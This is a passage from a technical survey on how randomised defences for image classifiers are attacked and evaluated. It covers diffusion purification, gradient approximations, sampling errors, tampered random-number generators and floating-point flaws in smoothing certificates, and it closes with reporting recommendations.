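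$$\bar\Delta_{y,i}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[Z(x+\eta)_i - Z(x+\eta)_y\big] + \big(Z(x)_y - Z(x)_i\big),$$

where $\eta$ is random noise. It rejects the image if this number is above a threshold for any class. The first term is large when noise often changes the prediction, and the second when the network is very confident without noise.

Standard attacks fail against this detector for opposite reasons. The Carlini-Wagner attack stops just past the boundary, where noise easily changes the answer, so the first term is high. PGD pushes the network to extreme confidence, which raises the second term. Roth and colleagues also combined PGD with EOT. The combination lowers the first term but leaves the confidence abnormally high, and they reported detecting 71.4% of adversarial examples at a budget of 8/255.

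Tramèr and colleagues changed what the attack was trying to achieve. They picked a natural image $x_t$ from another class and searched for a perturbed image $x'$ with the same logits, by minimising

$$\|Z(x') - Z(x_t)\|_2^2 .$$

The attack produced adversarial examples with ordinary confidence and always fooled the classifier. The detector caught only 17% of these examples when it used one type of noise, and 10% when it combined ten. Tramèr and colleagues then applied EOT to the same objective, so that the logits also matched under noise. After this change, the detector caught none of the adversarial examples and raised more alarms on natural images than on adversarial ones.

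*Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, by Hu and colleagues, adds a test of distance to the decision boundary. The detector rejects an image if noise changes the predicted probabilities too much, or if a gradient attack needs too many steps to change the label. Natural images usually pass both tests because they tolerate random noise but are close to the boundary in the worst direction. An adversarial example just past the boundary should fail the noise test, and one made with high confidence should fail the distance test.

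An image can avoid both failures by being quite stable under noise while still very close to the boundary. For example, an image with a flat boundary 0.116 away changes its label on only 1% of noisy copies at $\sigma = 0.05$. To find such an image, Tramèr and colleagues first made a high-confidence adversarial example with 100 steps of PGD, then searched along the straight line between it and the original image. If a point passed the noise test but was too far from the boundary, they moved towards the original. If it was close enough but unstable, they moved back towards the adversarial example. If it failed both tests, they started again with a new adversarial example.

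This search reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, with no detections on either. Hu and colleagues had tested their own adaptive attack, but it tried to optimise four loss terms at once, and such combinations are hard to balance.

The distance test was also flawed. It measures distance by counting gradient steps, but its version of PGD uses the raw gradient, whereas the standard $L_\infty$ version uses the gradient's sign. The length of the raw gradient ranges from less than 0.00001 when the network is confident to about 1 when it is undecided, so the number of steps depends heavily on confidence and is a poor measure of distance. Tramèr and colleagues think the defence would probably have been more effective with the standard version. Hu and colleagues told them that leaving out the sign was deliberate.

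Before publication, Tramèr and colleagues sent their findings to the inventors of all thirteen defences in their study. Twelve groups replied, and all confirmed that the attacks worked.

### Purification with diffusion models

Purification tries to remove a perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. An early example, *PixelDefend*, used a generative model to search for the most probable image within the budget around the input. Its inventors claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 and thought that attacking the whole system would be impractical. Athalye and colleagues reduced this accuracy to 9% using BPDA with the identity function, which approximates PixelDefend well because the purified image always stays close to the input.

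*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which is harder to attack. DiffPure adds Gaussian noise to the image, removes it with a diffusion model in many small steps, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Unlike denoised smoothing, it usually classifies a single purified copy and has no robustness certificate.

The paper reported that DiffPure largely outperformed adversarial training and earlier purification methods. It listed slow processing and sensitivity to colour changes as limitations. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack as 70.64%.

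Attacking DiffPure directly requires a gradient through every denoising step. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of each step, which can take more memory than a graphics card has. The DiffPure paper used the *adjoint method*, which avoids storing these results by solving a second equation backwards through the process. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

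Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed the gradient through a *surrogate process* instead. It removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. They ran 200 steps of PGD with 20 draws per step on 512 CIFAR-10 images, with perturbations of up to 8/255. DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with gradients from the adjoint method and 46.84% with gradients from the surrogate. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 63.60%.

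Many other papers on purification had relied on BPDA as their strongest test. Whenever Lee and Kim compared BPDA with more direct gradients, they found that it greatly overestimated the defence's robustness. DISCO, the last defence in the table, purifies images without a diffusion model.

| Defence | Accuracy under BPDA | Accuracy with direct or surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% |
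| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DISCO | 47.18% | 0.00% |

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) gives a plausible explanation. Blurring and JPEG compression leave an image almost unchanged, so the identity function approximates them reasonably well. Diffusion models make larger, structured changes even to clean images, so approximating them with the identity function gives misleading gradients.

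At 46.84%, DiffPure is about as robust as the early adversarially trained network that Athalye and colleagues attacked, which kept 47% at a similar budget. The 46.84% is an upper bound because the surrogate gradient is only approximate. *ADBM* (2024) computed the full gradient by recalculating intermediate results as needed instead of storing them all. With 100 denoising steps, DiffPure kept 45.83% accuracy when fresh noise was added at each step and 41.21% when it wasn't. Without fresh noise, a single denoising step gave almost the same robust accuracy (41.41%), so the long process that made DiffPure hard to attack added no measurable robustness.

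### Does purification remove the perturbation?

Diffusion-based purification is meant to drown out the perturbation with added noise, then restore a clean image with a diffusion model. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested this by letting the attacker know the random draws in advance. It concluded that these defences rely on randomness to evade the attack and have little ability to remove the perturbation. *Shared Vulnerabilities* similarly found that purification rarely restores the original image and more often smooths the perturbed regions.

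*DiffAttack* (2023) found that purification gave the highest robust accuracy with a moderate amount of added noise, because too little left it vulnerable and too much reduced accuracy on clean images. The paper attributes the vulnerability to gradients being easier to compute through shorter diffusion processes. Part of the apparent gain from longer processes may therefore come from weaker attacks.

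EOT, which averages gradients over random draws, should remove robustness that comes from randomness, but averaging over all draws can also fail. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes a "gradient dilemma", in which averaging over all purifications makes the attack ineffective. For example, if one draw's gradient is $(1, 0.1)$ and another's is $(-1, 0.1)$, their average is $(0, 0.1)$. A step along this average barely affects either draw, although an attack on the first draw alone might succeed quickly. DiffHammer therefore concentrates on the purifications that are easiest to fool.

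An attack that fools only some draws is still useful if the attacker can submit the same image several times. If each purification has a 10% chance of failing, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 fails. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, blame the high robustness reported for diffusion purification on inaccurate gradients and on tests that purify each adversarial image only once. They argue that the defence collapses once an evaluation accounts for the randomness and repeated submissions. They also argue that the attack's gradients act on the diffusion model itself, so that purification moves the image towards the wrong class instead of cleaning it.

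### Recent figures and the defenders' answers

Evaluations of purification still use few images because they need so much computation. With 200 PGD steps and 20 draws per step, each image takes 4,000 gradient computations, each through the entire denoising process. *Keep It Real* (2025) ran 100 steps of PGD with EOT against a diffusion defence, starting from 64 correctly classified images. After two days on two A100 graphics cards, worst-case accuracy fell to 14.1%, or nine of the 64 images. The paper notes that the defence sometimes misclassifies images by chance without any attack, which makes worst-case figures harder to interpret.

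*TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% on CIFAR-10 for a recent version of DiffPure under an attack from *DiffBreak*. The attack's perturbations vary slowly across the image, so they are hard for a denoiser to remove. It keeps the perturbed image looking like the original but has no fixed $L_\infty$ or $L_2$ budget, so the result can't be compared directly with the 46.84% at 8/255.

Defenders have responded with better purifiers and, in most cases, stronger tests. Lee and Kim proposed purifying an image several times with gradually changing noise levels, which improved robustness under their own attack. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) guides the denoising and reports the best results among purification methods under Lee and Kim's protocol. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* trains the diffusion model on adversarial perturbations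 because ordinary diffusion models don't remove them well. TARO reports that its method stays substantially more robust than DiffPure under the slowly varying attack, including when the adversarial examples come from DiffPure, though transferred examples are a weak test.

Accurate gradients are also becoming easier to compute. *NADD* (2026) uses a diffusion model with 38 steps, which is short enough to attack with full gradients, and tests it with 20 draws per step on 512 images. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) computes exact gradients with memory that doesn't grow with the number of purification steps, so memory limits no longer justify testing a defence only with approximate gradients.

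Some recent comparisons still use the weaker attack, AutoAttack. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) acknowledges that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion defences, and its main tests use 200 PGD steps with 20 draws and exact gradients. But it uses AutoAttack, with full gradients, to compare its method with adversarial training. That comparison probably favours purification, because AutoAttack works well on adversarially trained networks, which draw no random numbers.

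## What goes wrong when robustness is estimated by sampling?

Even with a strong attack, testing a randomised classifier means estimating probabilities from a limited number of random draws and test images. The resulting errors can make a defence look more or less robust than it is. Certificates have a further weakness, because they assume perfect random numbers and exact arithmetic.

### Random noise used in place of an attack

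The simplest mistake is to add random noise to an image many times, see no wrong answers, and conclude that no small perturbation can fool the classifier. This overestimates robustness. Suppose the decision boundary near an image is flat and lies at a distance of 0.2. Noise with $\sigma = 0.05$ crosses it only when the noise moves the image more than four standard deviations towards it, which has a probability of $\Phi(-4) \approx 0.000032$. The chance of seeing no errors in 10,000 draws is

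$$(1 - 0.000032)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.73.$$

The test therefore finds no errors 73% of the time, although an attacker who knows the right direction needs a step of only 0.2. Raising the chance of seeing at least one error to 95% takes about 95,000 noise draws at this distance, and about three billion if the boundary is 0.3 away.

Ten thousand draws without an error show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If the boundary were flat, it would have to be at least 0.17 from the image. But a curved boundary could pass much closer and still produce so few errors. The remedy is to search for the harmful direction with an attack such as PGD, and to use random noise only to check that the attack hasn't missed errors that are easy to find.

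### Robustness to most perturbations

Random sampling is the right way to estimate how often a classifier fails when no adversary chooses the perturbation. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and Teh, 2018) estimates the probability that a network violates a required property, such as keeping the same label, when its inputs come from a stated distribution.

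This probability can be far too small for plain sampling, so they adapt *multi-level splitting*, a method for estimating the probability of rare events. Let $s(x)$ be a score that reaches zero when the network makes a mistake, such as the best wrong class's logit minus the correct class's. The method sets a series of rising levels $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_m = 0$ and uses

$$\Pr[s \ge 0] = \Pr[s \ge L_1]\,\prod_{k=2}^{m} \Pr[s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1}].$$

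At each level, the program keeps the inputs with the highest scores, copies them, and moves the copies at random without letting their scores fall below the level. If one input in ten passes each level, nine levels are enough to reach an event with a probability of one in a billion, so a few thousand inputs per level can replace billions of independent draws.

Webb and colleagues argue that estimating the probability of failure tells users more than formal verification does. When a network can fail, a verifier reports only that it could not verify the property, whereas a probability shows how common the failures are. Their method agreed with formal verification on benchmark problems and also worked on larger networks. Any failure it finds proves that the property does not hold, but if it finds none, the result is only a statistical estimate.

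Robey (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, uses a similar idea for training. The classifier has to be right for most perturbations instead of all of them:

$$\Pr_{\delta}\big[f(x+\delta) = y\big] \ge 1 - \rho,$$

where $\rho$ is a small tolerated failure rate. The argument for this is that adversarial training can be too conservative, sacrificing ordinary accuracy to protect against a few rare perturbations. Robey reports a good balance between average and worst-case performance on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with considerably less computation than adversarial training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* points to precedents in other fields. Smoothed analysis, for example, judges an algorithm by how it performs on slightly randomised inputs, because the worst possible input may almost never occur.

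This is a good argument when perturbations come from a source like a camera sensor, but not when they come from an attacker, who will look for the exceptions. The image in the example above keeps its label on 99.997% of noisy copies, so it meets the condition even with $\rho = 0.0001$, but an attacker whose budget slightly exceeds 0.2 can fool the classifier every time. Probabilistic robustness therefore needs its own column in a table of results, with the noise distribution and $\rho$ stated.

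### Counting lucky draws as successful attacks

Sampling can also make a defence look worse than it is. An attack usually produces many candidate images, and an evaluator might stop at the first one that the classifier gets wrong. Suppose there are 100 candidates and each fools the classifier on 2% of draws. The chance that at least one appears to succeed is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87,$$

yet that image will fool the classifier on only 2% of new draws. Checking the image after each of 200 PGD steps raises the chance of a false success to 98%, and restarting the attack raises it further.

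The remedy is to choose the final image first and then score it on fresh draws. Randomised smoothing takes a fresh sample before issuing a certificate for the same reason. Measuring how often the classifier gets the unaltered image wrong also helps. If it gets both the attacked and the unaltered image wrong on 2% of draws, the attack has had no effect.

A 2% failure rate matters if an attacker can keep submitting the same image until it works. The evaluator should then report the failure rate per submission and the number of submissions allowed. Counting the image only as "broken" would hide the difference between an attack that nearly always works and one that needs 50 attempts.

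### Which classifier is being tested?

The number of draws behind each prediction also affects the result. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, met this problem when they tested a defence that purifies images with an *energy-based model*, a network trained to give natural-looking images low values of a function $U$. The defence starts from the input and repeats the step

$$X_{k+1} = X_k - \frac{\tau^2}{2}\nabla U(X_k) + \tau\,\eta_k,$$

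where $\eta_k$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\tau$ sets the step size. Each step moves the image slightly towards lower values of $U$ and adds a little noise. After 1,500 steps, an ordinary classifier labels the result.

Hill and colleagues argue that the thing to evaluate is the average over all runs,

$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[f(T(x))\big],$$

where $T(x)$ is the purified image and $f$ gives the classifier's logits. Because $F$ is a fixed function of the image, there is a definite fact about whether an attack has changed its answer. It is also exactly what an attack with averaged gradients tries to fool.

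Hill and colleagues criticise earlier evaluations, by both attackers and defenders, for using too few draws to estimate $F$. Evaluators typically judged an image on a single draw, or on the 10 to 30 draws that the attack used for its gradients. Hill and colleagues found many images whose predicted label kept changing with about 10 draws but was consistently correct with about 150. Using too few draws can therefore make the averaged classifier look less robust than it is.

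A calculation shows why the number of draws matters so much. Suppose the correct class's average lead is 0.3 times the standard deviation of the lead in a single draw, and the attack has no effect on the image, so every error is due to chance. If the averages are roughly normally distributed, the error rates are as follows.

| Draws per verdict | Chance of a wrong verdict | Chance of at least one in 50 checks |
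|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | over 99% |
| 10 | 17% | over 99% |
| 30 | 5% | 92% |
| 150 | 0.01% | 0.6% |

The number of draws an image needs depends on the size of its lead. An image with a lead of only 0.1 standard deviations would need nine times as many as 150 for the same reliability, and one with a large lead would need very few. Evaluators have to find the right number for each defence by increasing it until the verdicts stop changing.

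Using 150 draws at every step of the attack would take too much computation, so Hill and colleagues check in two stages. The attack computes its gradient from 15 draws, which also give a provisional label. If that label is wrong, the program purifies the image another 150 times and counts a success only if the label from the larger average is also wrong. This removes most lucky successes, but the attack can trigger the second check many times, and Hill and colleagues think that some of the successes they saw after hundreds of steps were still due to chance. Checking the final image once more on fresh draws would measure how many of them were.

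On the full CIFAR-10 test set, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, 50 attack steps and five restarts, the defence kept 54.9% accuracy. The published figures used for comparison were 45.8% for standard adversarial training and 56.4% for TRADES. One pass over the test set took two and a half days on four graphics cards.

However, careful scoring can't make up for a weak attack. The attack used BPDA with the identity function, which Lee and Kim found greatly overestimates the robustness of diffusion purifiers. Like those purifiers, the energy-based defence changes images through a long, noisy process, so its true robust accuracy could be well below 54.9%.

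It is also unclear who would use the averaged classifier, since purifying an image 150 times takes 225,000 steps, each with a gradient computation. Someone who averages only 10 runs to save time gets a less reliable classifier, to which the figure for $F$ doesn't apply. The evaluation should use as many draws as the deployed system will. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, report a related problem with smoothing, where the settings that give high certified robustness are very different from the ones that stop black-box attacks while preserving accuracy.

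There are sensible ways to define the classifier other than averaging. Potdevin, Nowotka and Ganesh (2019), in *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, considered software in which every installed copy has its own random seed, such as a phone app. They counted how many of 128 copies each adversarial example fooled. With a deterministic classifier, an example that fools one copy fools them all. With random defences, the share of examples that fooled most or all copies fell as the number of copies grew, though some examples seemed unaffected by the randomness.

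Potdevin and colleagues averaged most of their accuracy figures over ten seeds, on up to 35,104 ImageNet images, so those estimates are precise. But they made the adversarial examples for the undefended network, even though they assume an attacker who knows everything except the seeds. Their finding that the simplest defence, adding noise to the input, did best overall is therefore little evidence of how it would perform against attacks designed to account for the noise.

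### Too few images and training runs

Testing on only a few hundred images adds a separate sampling error. If a classifier gets 50% of a random sample right, the 95% margin of error is about $1.96\sqrt{0.25/n}$ for $n$ images.

| Test images | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 64 | ±12.2 points |
| 500 | ±4.4 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point |

This error can go in either direction. Lee and Kim's figure of 46.84% for DiffPure, from 512 images, has a 95% interval of roughly 42.5% to 51.2%. The 14.1% in *Keep It Real*, from nine of 64 images, has an interval of about 7% to 25%. Both results still show that the defences are much weaker than first reported, but neither is precise enough to distinguish defences that differ by one or two points.

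Adding draws per image reduces the margin of error less than adding images. Suppose the model classifies half of the images correctly on 90% of draws and the other half on 10%. Scoring 500 images on one draw each gives a margin of ±4.4 points in average accuracy. Scoring each of them on 150 draws reduces the margin only to ±3.5, because most of the uncertainty comes from which images are in the sample. Scoring 1,500 images on one draw each reduces it to ±2.5 and uses a fiftieth as many draws in total.

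Two defences are easier to compare if evaluators test them on the same images. If both get the same result on 460 of 500 images, and one is right on 25 of the other 40 while the other is right on the remaining 15, the difference is 2 points, with a margin of ±2.5 points. With a separate set of 500 images for each defence and accuracy of about 50%, the margin would be ±6.2 points. The 2-point difference is inconclusive either way, but using the same images means far fewer are needed for a clear answer. Publishing the result for every image lets other researchers make this comparison.

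None of these margins allow for differences between training runs. Training the same network again with another random seed gives different weights and usually a slightly different accuracy. If the standard deviation between runs is 1 point, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and a gap of up to 2.8 points could easily be due to chance. Reporting only the best run also biases the result in the defender's favour, since the best of five runs is on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. The remedy is to train the network several times and report the mean and the spread.

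Many papers report robust accuracy to one or two decimal places without a confidence interval. Hill and colleagues measured their 54.9% on 10,000 images, so sampling the images adds only about ±1 point of uncertainty. With a few hundred images, the uncertainty is large enough that the decimals mean very little.

### Tampered random numbers

A smoothing certificate allows for sampling error, but not for noise with the wrong distribution. Suppose a program should use $\sigma = 0.25$ but adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.20. For an image 0.3 from a flat decision boundary, the predicted class then gets 93.3% of the votes, since $\Phi(0.3/0.20) = 0.933$. The certified radius comes out as $0.25 \times 1.5 = 0.375$, which is 25% too large. Taking more samples would reduce the sampling error but leave the radius too large.

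*Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) shows how an attacker could cause such errors deliberately. The attacker can't change the network or the image, but can alter the software that generates random numbers. There is a precedent in cryptography, where the US National Security Agency placed a backdoor in Dual EC DRBG, a random-number generator that a widely used encryption library adopted as its default.

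The attacks target PCG64, NumPy's default random number generator. NumPy makes each normally distributed number from a random 64-bit integer. Eight bits choose a slice of the bell curve, one bit sets the sign, and the other 55 set the position within the slice. One attack flips the sign bit of some numbers so that the noise is more often positive. Another changes the eight slice bits so that more of the noise is close to zero. A third, which skews the other 55 bits, had much less effect.

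Noise that is always positive brightens every copy of the image and varies only about 60% as much as ordinary Gaussian noise. The copies are therefore more alike, and the classifier's votes on them tend to agree, but the formula still multiplies by the full $\sigma$.

The table shows results for 500 CIFAR-10 images at $\sigma = 0.25$, with 10,000 draws per image. It covers the images that received the same class with and without tampering.

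| Change to the noise | Radius at least 1.5 times too large | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 28% of images | 81 times |
| Slightly more often positive | 9% | 18 times |
| Closer to zero, strongest version | 26% | 41 times |
| Closer to zero, mildest version | 7% | 6 times |

The 81-fold increase overstates the damage because the image's original radius was tiny. No radius can exceed 0.80 with these settings, so the original was at most 0.01. The share of images with badly inflated radii is a better measure of the damage. An attacker could also make radii smaller, which would force the user to draw more samples or leave the image without a useful certificate.

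The strongest attacks may also be noticeable. When Dahiya and colleagues replaced the noise directly with its always-positive version, correct answers fell from 374 to 314 out of 500. A user who knew the expected accuracy would probably notice this drop of 12 percentage points, although Dahiya and colleagues describe it as nominal.

Milder tampering is harder to detect. The US standards body NIST publishes a suite of 15 tests for random-number generators. The suite needed sequences longer than 100,000 bits to clearly detect the mildest versions of the two more effective attacks, but the recommended minimum for the three most useful tests is 100 bits. With a million bits, those tests detected every attack. So the claim that the NIST suite misses the tampering is true only for its default settings.

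Testing the finished noise for normality also helps. The Shapiro-Wilk test, applied to 5,000 numbers, detected every version of the two attacks except the mildest of those that moved noise towards zero. Dahiya and colleagues recommend running several normality tests on about 100,000 numbers. They also recommend developing separate standards for machine learning, because smoothing needs numbers with the right distribution, while cryptography mainly needs unpredictable ones. They suggest separate tests for approving a system and for monitoring it in use, because the NIST suite takes hours to run.

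### Rounding errors

Certificates can be wrong even if nobody tampers with anything, because computers round the results of calculations. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built a classifier that exploits this. For a fixed pixel value $a$, it answers 1 if

$$(x \ominus a) \oplus a = x$$

and 0 otherwise, where the circled signs mean subtraction and addition with rounding. In exact arithmetic the two sides are always equal. With rounding, they are nearly always equal if $x$ is a noisy version of $a$, but often differ if $x$ started from another value.

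An example with three significant digits shows how rounding leaves a trace of the original pixel in the noisy one. Let $a = 0.824$ and let the noise be 0.0123. Adding the noise to a pixel of value $a$ gives 0.8363, which rounds to 0.836. Subtracting $a$ gives 0.012, and adding it back gives 0.836 again, so the classifier answers 1. If the pixel was originally 0, its noisy value is 0.0123. Subtracting $a$ gives $-0.8117$, which rounds to $-0.812$, and adding $a$ back gives 0.012. This has lost the last digit of 0.0123, so the classifier answers 0.

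With $\sigma = 0.5$ and 100,000 draws, smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 around a pixel value of 210/255 (about 0.82). That radius includes a pixel value of 0, but there the classifier output 1 on only 46% of draws, so the smoothed prediction was different. The certificate was therefore false, and bad luck in the sampling was not the cause.

The same trick works on whole images. Voráček and Hein describe a classifier that sorts 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images into two groups of classes. It appears to have 100% certified accuracy at a radius of 3, although every image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest company could use such a classifier to fake certificates on a test set it knew in advance.

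The problem seems to affect honestly trained networks very little. Voráček and Hein compared the usual procedure with a repaired one on 500 test images, and the certified accuracies never differed by more than 0.4 percentage points, or two images. They point out that finding no failure in these networks doesn't prove the usual procedure is safe.

Voráček and Hein avoid the rounding problem by making the noisy image consist of whole brightness steps. Their program draws random 64-bit integers and converts them into whole-number noise, using thresholds computed to very high precision. Adding whole numbers causes no rounding error. The method is equivalent to adding Gaussian noise and rounding the result before it enters the network, so the rounding becomes part of the base classifier and the original theorem applies. Another possible repair would be to prove that rounding can't change the network's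 answer on any noisy copy, but the standard bound on how much a deep network can magnify a small error is a factor of $10^{30}$ or more, which is too large to be useful here.

The repair takes almost no extra time if the program generates the noise once and reuses it for every image. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image this way took 9.87 seconds, compared with 9.82 for the usual method and 31.7 with fresh noise for each image. Reusing the noise keeps each certificate's failure rate at 0.1%, but one unlucky sample could produce several false certificates. Any estimate of the number of false certificates in a test set has to allow for this.

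Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked certificates without designing special classifiers to break them. Their method finds the direction of the nearest boundary, takes a step as long as the certified radius, and then tries many perturbations that differ only slightly from this step. It succeeds if one of them changes the classifier's answer and has a computed length within the radius. Against randomised smoothing on MNIST, it succeeded on up to 21.11% of images, although the certificates allowed for a failure rate of only 0.1%.

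The 21% success rate against neural networks may include perturbations that were slightly too long, because the attack measured their length with ordinary arithmetic and rounding could make them appear short enough. When Jin and colleagues attacked linear classifiers trained on MNIST, success rates reached 23.24% with ordinary arithmetic but only 0.16% with a guaranteed upper limit on the perturbation's length. Smoothing also normally leaves some margin, because it uses a lower limit on the vote share. Tiny rounding errors alone therefore seem unlikely to explain the 21% success rate.

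Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius does not always work, because the rounding error grows with the number of calculations and the size of the numbers. Jin and colleagues constructed linear classifiers that they could fool even after subtracting 0.1. They recommend computing the radius with *interval arithmetic*, which replaces each number with a range certain to contain the exact value, and reporting the lower end of the final range. This reduced the attack's success on random linear classifiers to zero. For smoothing, it could correct the radius calculation, but it would not remove the trace that rounding leaves in the noisy images.

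### How to report a randomised defence

No single standard covers all these problems. Tramèr and colleagues give general advice on designing attacks, but warn that nobody can automate the process because each defence needs its own attack. The steps below combine their advice with the remedies above and the evaluations of purification published up to 2026.

1. **Define the classifier.** State how many draws it uses for each prediction, whether it votes or averages, and whether the seed is fixed. Test it with the settings it will have in use.
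2. **Attack the complete defence.** Include the random and preprocessing steps, and use exact gradients if possible, since memory limits no longer prevent this.
3. **Show that the attack has levelled off.** Recent tests of purification often use 20 draws per step and 200 steps, but these numbers are only a starting point. Increase both and plot the accuracy. Try an attack without gradients as well.
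4. **Check the attack's objective.** A higher loss should always mean a more successful attack. An average of losses doesn't guarantee this, so track the share of draws that the attack fools too.
5. **Score the final images on fresh draws.** Report the failure rate for each image, with and without the attack. If attackers can resubmit an image, also report the chance of at least one success in a stated number of attempts.
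6. **Report the uncertainty.** Give the number of images, a confidence interval, and the spread over several training runs. Compare defences on the same images.
7. **Describe how certificates were computed.** Give the noise level, the number of draws, the permitted failure rate, the random-number generator and the numerical precision. For images, use noise in whole brightness steps, and say whether different images share the same noise.
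8. **Release the code and the trained weights.** Otherwise other researchers have to rebuild the defence, as happened with the Barrage of Random Transforms, and can't settle how robust the original was.

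## Does randomness itself make a classifier harder to fool?

A randomised defence usually does more than make each answer unpredictable. It may also train the network on noise, purify the image or average many answers. One can isolate the effect of the unpredictability by comparing the defence with a version that uses the same noise every time.

### Attacking before the draw

The main argument for randomness is that attackers must choose a perturbation before the classifier draws its random numbers. Suppose network A misclassifies an image only if a certain patch gets brighter, and network B only if the same patch gets darker. An attacker can always fool either network alone. If the defender picks one of them by coin toss after the image arrives, no perturbation works more than half the time.

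For any randomised classifier $f(x; r)$ and any budget,

$$\max_{\delta}\,\Pr_r\big[f(x+\delta;\, r) \neq y\big] \;\le\; \Pr_r\big[\text{some } \delta \text{ fools } f(\cdot\,;\, r)\big].$$

The left side is the best success rate for an attacker who doesn't know the draw, and the right side is the rate for one who does. In the example they are 1/2 and 1. Hiding the draw never helps an attacker who has a single attempt. It makes no difference if one perturbation fools the classifier on every vulnerable draw, so the benefit to the defender depends on how much the perturbations that succeed differ between draws.

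Separately trained networks seem to have different weak spots. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) trained networks with the same architecture from different starting weights and found adversarial examples in different places for each. The comparison covers only two randomly selected input dimensions, so the networks could still share weak spots in other dimensions.

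Randomness also hinders attackers who can only submit images and compare the outputs. Suppose a small change to the image raises the wrong class's score by a tenth of the standard deviation of the noise in that score. With one query before the change and one after, the attacker correctly sees an improvement only 53% of the time. To be right 95% of the time, the attacker needs about 540 queries for each version of the image, compared with one for a deterministic classifier.

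Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) criticise random preprocessing in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, but accept that it hinders attackers with few queries. They add that an attacker may be able to work out which transformations the defence uses and average over them on a local copy. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) similarly found that randomness in preprocessing helped against attackers with partial knowledge, but that adaptive white-box attacks defeated all three defences in the study.

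### When does a mixture beat its best member?

A mixture is a classifier that picks one of several networks at random for each prediction. Suppose the defender mixes networks A and B with equal probability. Let $b$ be the share of images on which an attacker can fool only A, and $c$ the share on which only B can be fooled. On a share $d$, the attacker can fool either network but never both with the same perturbation, and on a share $e$ one perturbation fools both. The error rates under attack are then

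$$\text{A: } b+d+e, \qquad \text{B: } c+d+e, \qquad \text{mixture: } \tfrac{1}{2}(b+c+d)+e.$$

The mixture beats both networks exactly when $d$ is larger than the difference between $b$ and $c$. With $b = 10\%$, $c = 20\%$ and $d = 20\%$, the mixture has an error rate of $25\% + e$, compared with $30\% + e$ for A. If $d$ is only 5%, the mixture's rate is $17.5\% + e$, which is worse than A's $15\% + e$. Mixing a good network with a much weaker one therefore helps only if the two often have different weak spots.

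Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, prove a more general result in favour of mixing. They treat attack and defence as a game in which the attacker is penalised by $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, for each image altered. They show that the game has no pure Nash equilibrium, so whatever classifier and attack the two sides choose, at least one side would gain by switching. They then take any classifier $h_1$ and the classifier $h_2$ that does best against the best attack on $h_1$. Using $h_1$ with probability $\alpha$ and $h_2$ otherwise gives a better worst-case score than $h_1$ alone, provided $\alpha$ is larger than both $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$.

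This theorem depends heavily on the penalty $\lambda$ that the attacker incurs for each attack. Mixing in $h_2$ gives the attacker new targets, because $h_2$ has weak spots of its own. With $\lambda = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.8$, an attack on one of these succeeds only 20% of the time, which is too rarely to justify the penalty of 0.3, so the attacker leaves them alone. For a smaller $\lambda$, $\alpha$ has to be closer to 1, which makes the mixture almost deterministic. If there is no penalty, no value of $\alpha$ meets the theorem's condition. The theorem therefore has little bearing on the standard test, in which the attacker may alter every image within the budget without penalty.

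*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) lets both the attacker and the defender randomise. It proves that the game then always has an approximate equilibrium, so an approximately optimal randomised defence exists. This doesn't imply that the defence is much better than a good deterministic one.

Pinot and colleagues also built a mixture for CIFAR-10. It used an adversarially trained network 80% of the time and, for the other 20%, a second network trained on adversarial examples made for the first. They reported 55% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 8/255 and 80% on clean images, compared with 42% and 83% for adversarial training alone.

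The 55% looks too high. An attacker could ignore the second network and attack only the first. If the first is as robust as the adversarially trained baseline, it keeps 42% accuracy. Even if the second network then classifies every image correctly, the mixture's accuracy is at most

$$0.8 \times 42\% + 0.2 \times 100\% = 53.6\%.$$

So the attack in the paper seems to have done worse than one that ignores a fifth of the defence. Sampling error can't be the reason, because Pinot and colleagues knew both networks and their weights and could average over them exactly. Perhaps the two networks' gradients partly cancelled, as in the "gradient dilemma" that DiffHammer describes for purification. Whatever the cause, the experiment doesn't show that the mixture is close to 13 points more robust than its first member.

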